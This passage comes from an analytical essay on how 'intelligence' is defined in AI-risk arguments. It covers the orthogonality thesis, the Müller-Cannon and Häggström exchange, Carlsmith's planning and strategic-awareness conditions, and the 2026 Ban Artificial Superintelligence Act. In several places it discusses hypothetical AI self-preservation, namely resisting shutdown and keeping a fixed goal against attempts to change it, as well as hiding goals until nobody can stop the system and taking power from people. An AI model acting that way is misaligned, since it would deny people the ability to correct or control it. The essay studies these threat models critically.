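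She may instead mean that the model doesn't decide for legal reasons. Researchers could change the names of the two sides, which should make no difference, and then change a legally decisive fact. If the names affect the decision and the fact doesn't, she has good evidence for her view. If it is the other way round, she has some reason to change her mind.

The remark about predicting text could also support a specific forecast. If models miss what judges leave unwritten, they should agree with judges less often on appeals than on routine cases, where the written rules usually decide the outcome. If they agree equally often on both, the explanation is probably wrong.

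Or she may believe that a machine should never decide a case against someone, however well it decides. No test result would change her mind, and she can defend this view without saying anything about whether the model is intelligent.

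## The two definitions in arguments about AI risk

Arguments that AI could destroy humanity also use the word "intelligent", and two philosophers think that the best known of them changes its meaning halfway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is realistic, and people would not be able to control it.
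2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk, meaning that it might wipe out humanity.

The claim about control goes back at least to Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might get so far ahead. A machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The claim about goals is the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains it by comparing intelligence and goals to the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't limit its position on the other. Similarly,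 a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal.

### Müller and Cannon's charge

Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the claim about control, it must mean general intelligence, which people have and a superintelligent machine would have more of. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so such a machine presumably could too. In the orthogonality thesis, it must mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal without questioning it. If Müller and Cannon are right, the argument uses the word in two senses, so its conclusion doesn't follow.

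They try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both claims are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. A man brought up to count grains of sand could think about his life and stop, and they see no reason why a far more intelligent machine couldn't do the same.

If both claims are about instrumental intelligence, the claim about control looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person and threatens nobody, because it can't take account of anything except the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to notice that electricity, money and its opponent's weaknesses also affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon ask why such a program could conclude, as the standard argument assumes, that killing everyone would improve its chances, but could never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go."

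They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who keeps rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this general still wants to win the war and has changed her mind only about the means, which requires only instrumental intelligence. A better example would be a general who decides that the war is unjust and resigns.

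### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, because people can, but it would need a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and someone suggests that it should protect ecosystems instead. It would still have the paperclip goal while considering the suggestion, so it would choose whichever option produced more paperclips, which would usually mean carrying on as before.

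Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine unless it switches its goal to protecting ecosystems, and offers it 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine changes its goal because this will result in more paperclips.

Such a machine could understand human ethics perfectly well without caring about it, just as a burglar knows the owners want to keep their television and takes it anyway. The danger depends on what a machine would do, and Müller and Cannon's question about the Go program is only about what it could think.

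Häggström is right that being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up. People sometimes revise their goals after reflection, as Müller and Cannon point out, but people have also reflected for years and kept terrible goals. The argument requires only that some highly capable systems could have harmful goals and keep them, not that every level of intelligence is compatible with every goal. And because the argument is about risk, it requires only that people might lose control. Stated this way, it can use the instrumental definition of intelligence throughout, which removes the equivocation.

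The orthogonality thesis supports only the modest conclusion that highly capable machines could have harmful goals. A possible combination can still be very rare, like a poker hand with four aces. How often such machines would have harmful goals depends on how people build and train them, and the thesis gives no estimate of this.

Häggström's explanation of why the machine would keep its goal also assumes a good deal about how the machine works. The machine has to plan, by predicting what will happen if it keeps the goal and if it doesn't, then comparing the results by a single fixed standard. An equally capable machine that acted from learned habits, or had several conflicting goals, might not protect any of them in this way. A machine may also turn out to be confused about what it wants, which Häggström suggests is partly why people's goals are flexible.

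### If some goals really are better

Häggström accepts that his reply could fail if moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants, is true. For the reply to fail, any sufficiently intelligent machine would also have to be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it would have to make the machine act accordingly. Häggström calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If they hold, a superintelligent paperclip machine would probably give up paperclips. He admits that his reply is slightly circular here, since it starts from a machine with a fixed final goal, which the Tall Order would rule out.

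Philosophers disagree about every part of the Tall Order. The link between moral knowledge and action seems especially doubtful, since people often do what they believe is wrong. Müller and Cannon consider a machine that has moral insight but no motivation to act on it, and they ask for more argument that such a machine is possible. Even if the Tall Order is true, a machine might be able to overpower people long before it was intelligent enough to work out the moral truth.

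Doing what is morally right might not be good for people either. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. A machine acting on this would have a reason to turn human brains into matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests that if we could choose the machine's values, we might keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the machine convert the rest of the accessible universe.

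Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Machines might revise their goals until they settle on one of a limited number of stable ones. Engineers could not then choose a machine's goal freely, but they could try to start it close to a good one.

Müller and Cannon suggest that defenders of the standard argument could say that no goal is better than any other, but think this would leave those defenders unable even to discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström, who doubts moral realism, replies that he discusses ethical questions almost every day. He concludes that the risk is above zero because nobody can be certain of the Tall Order. That conclusion would hold even if the chance were one in a trillion, so his own estimate of about 10% for the next hundred years needs support from other arguments.

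### Two different distinctions

Instrumental intelligence covers finding ways to reach goals, while general intelligence also covers judging the goals. Capability-based and mechanism-based definitions differ in whether results are enough for a system to count as intelligent. One can therefore define either kind of intelligence by capability or by mechanism.

| | Defined by capability | Defined by mechanism |
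|---|---|---|
| Instrumental intelligence | Achieves its goals in many environments | Reasons about means and compares plans |
| General intelligence | Does almost all the cognitive tasks people do, including answering ethical questions | Reflects on its goals and revises them for reasons |

Bostrom seems to use both kinds of definition. He defines a superintelligence by capability, as a mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest", and adds that this leaves open how it works. But when he explains the orthogonality thesis, he takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", and writes about searching for the best plans. Reasoning and searching are ways of working, although the words, like "planning", can also describe a task that a system does by any method.

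If Bostrom is defining intelligence by how a system works, the argument has another gap, which Müller and Cannon don't discuss. The orthogonality thesis would cover only systems that reason and plan, and a superintelligence might do neither. The thesis is easier to believe about systems that plan. For example, Stockfish compares positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and if someone reversed that comparison, the same search would find terrible moves. A network that had learned only to output good moves would need retraining to output bad ones.

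New training would probably change the goals of a system that doesn't plan, and breeders have used inherited variation to produce both fierce dogs and gentle ones. High capability therefore seems compatible with many different goals in non-planning systems too, though replacing one goal with another may be harder.

### Understanding what people mean

On the Munk Debates podcast, Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated whether trying to build true AI is among the greatest threats to humanity's survival. Mitchell argued that it isn't. She said a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when we give it incomplete instructions. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack the common sense of ordinary people, so it shouldn't be called superhumanly intelligent. Russell replied that a powerful system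 could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, and that it is very hard to express everything we value as a single objective.

The machine would still use up the energy if Russell called it "powerful" instead of "intelligent". If Mitchell meant only that such a machine shouldn't be called intelligent, she and Russell could both be right.

She may also have been making a prediction. To get hold of so much energy, the machine would have to outwit everyone who tried to stop it, and a machine that couldn't understand a simple request would probably fail. This is a good reason to worry less about disasters caused by misunderstanding, but it is little reason to worry less about a machine that understands the request and has other goals. A lawyer looking for a loophole, for example, knows what the contract's authors meant. Testers can check whether a system understands an instruction separately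 from whether it follows it, by asking what the instruction meant and then watching what the system does.

### Cognitive ability and power

An argument can also go wrong by confusing cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals. Vinding draws this distinction in *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, which discusses the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. A clever head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. People can keep away from lions because they have hands, speech, tools and a long history of culture, as well as brains. Similarly, a machine might be better than any person at mathematics and strategy but lack the money, equipment or helpers to take over anything.

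Vinding also doubts that there is a threshold of intelligence beyond which a machine would rapidly improve itself. In Vinding's view, what we call intelligence is a large collection of tools, and progress comes from many of them developing together. Better materials let people harvest more energy, for example, which leads to better knowledge and still better materials. Like a measure of intelligence, a country's gross domestic product is a single informative number that depends on countless things, and people don't seem to fear that it will suddenly explode at a certain level.

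An intelligence explosion may need less than Vinding supposes. It requires machines that are good at designing better machines, along with enough computers and experiments, but not a single scale of intelligence or power over the world. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

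Doubling the speed of progress is not an explosion, and shortages of chips or electricity could still limit it. Vinding's distinction matters more for a takeover, which would require more than cognitive ability. Vinding adds that a more technologically advanced society would have more capable defenders and might know more about the risks.

### Which risks depend on planning

In his report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three properties, one concerning a system's results and two concerning what happens inside it. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, hacking and persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model represents, accurately enough, what the system could gain by getting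 and keeping power over people.

Some risks require all three properties, but others require only capability.

| What happens | Capability | Planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to break into a bank's computers | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| AI speeds up AI research | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| A system resists shutdown because its training rewarded that | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
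| A system works out in a new situation that it should resist shutdown | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| A system hides its goals until nobody can stop it | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Planning is most important to the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that systems with very different final goals will pursue some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Russell's example is a machine that realises it "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". To realise this, the machine has to represent a future in which someone has switched it off and the coffee never arrives.

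A system that doesn't plan could also learn to resist shutdown. Lind's simulated ravens learned to take a stone because it had led to food, and a system could learn to avoid its off switch in the same way. But the simulated ravens would have no reason to pick up a new tool, however useful, and the instrumental convergence thesis similarly gives no reason to expect a system that doesn't plan to protect itself in situations unlike its training. If we could show that a system doesn't plan, we would have less reason to fear that it was scheming.

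Ben may be right that a system that doesn't plan isn't intelligent, but it could still be dangerous. Müller and Cannon, who reject the standard argument, think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A criminal, for example, could supply the goal and the plan, so the system would need neither. Great harm can also happen without any planner, as it did when the influenza virus of 1918 killed tens of millions of people.

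### A law against superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. An earlier press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill aims to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill has little chance of passing while Republicans control Congress.

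According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the Act defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The Act would also pause work on any system whose training takes at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

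The Act would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason reports that the Act defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Stan adds that the sponsors' summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

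| Provision | Kind |
|---|---|
| Beats people in most domains or tasks | Capability |
| Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Capability, unless "plan" means a way of working |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Capability |
| Can get round restrictions and hack into computers | Capability |
| Can change its own functions | Capability, although what it changes is its mechanism |
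| Takes at least 10^25 operations to train | Neither: the amount of computing |

Capability is a sensible basis for a law meant to keep people in control, since a machine could overpower them however it worked. A ban on systems that plan internally would also be hard to enforce, because a company could point out that its network has no search step, and prosecutors would need experiments like those on the Sokoban network to prove that it plans anyway. Courts would therefore do better to read "plan" as producing a plan that works. Otherwise, that part of the definition would miss a system that could destroy humanity without comparing possible futures.

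Small differences in wording can change which systems a capability-based law covers. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Chen and colleagues had argued in February that AI could already do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. If they were right, the summary's wording would have covered existing models. The Act as introduced covers only systems that beat people in most domains. Whether any current model does so depends partly on how one counts domains, and researchers who design tests of general intelligence divide them differently.

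Reason objects that the precursor traits would make existing AI illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the sponsors said in September that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Cappelletti reports that some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

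The objection is convincing if the sponsors described today's models correctly. They might reply that they want to pause advanced AI anyway, but banning possession of current models goes much further than pausing development of new ones. The problem is partly that the quoted wording doesn't give the range and conditions that a capability claim needs. To "automate" AI research could mean doing all of it without people, or only some of it, as many ordinary programs do.

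Reason also complains that the Act would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Other laws differ on this. In many countries it is legal to own a car that can go far above the speed limit, but illegal to own a machine gun, even if the owner never fires it. If an AI system could escape human control on its first attempt, acting only after it escaped would be too late. But if the danger comes from companies letting AI design its successors without supervision, a law could ban that practice without banning the systems.

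In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The original Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The new bill would have to make clear whether it bans the practice or every system capable of it.
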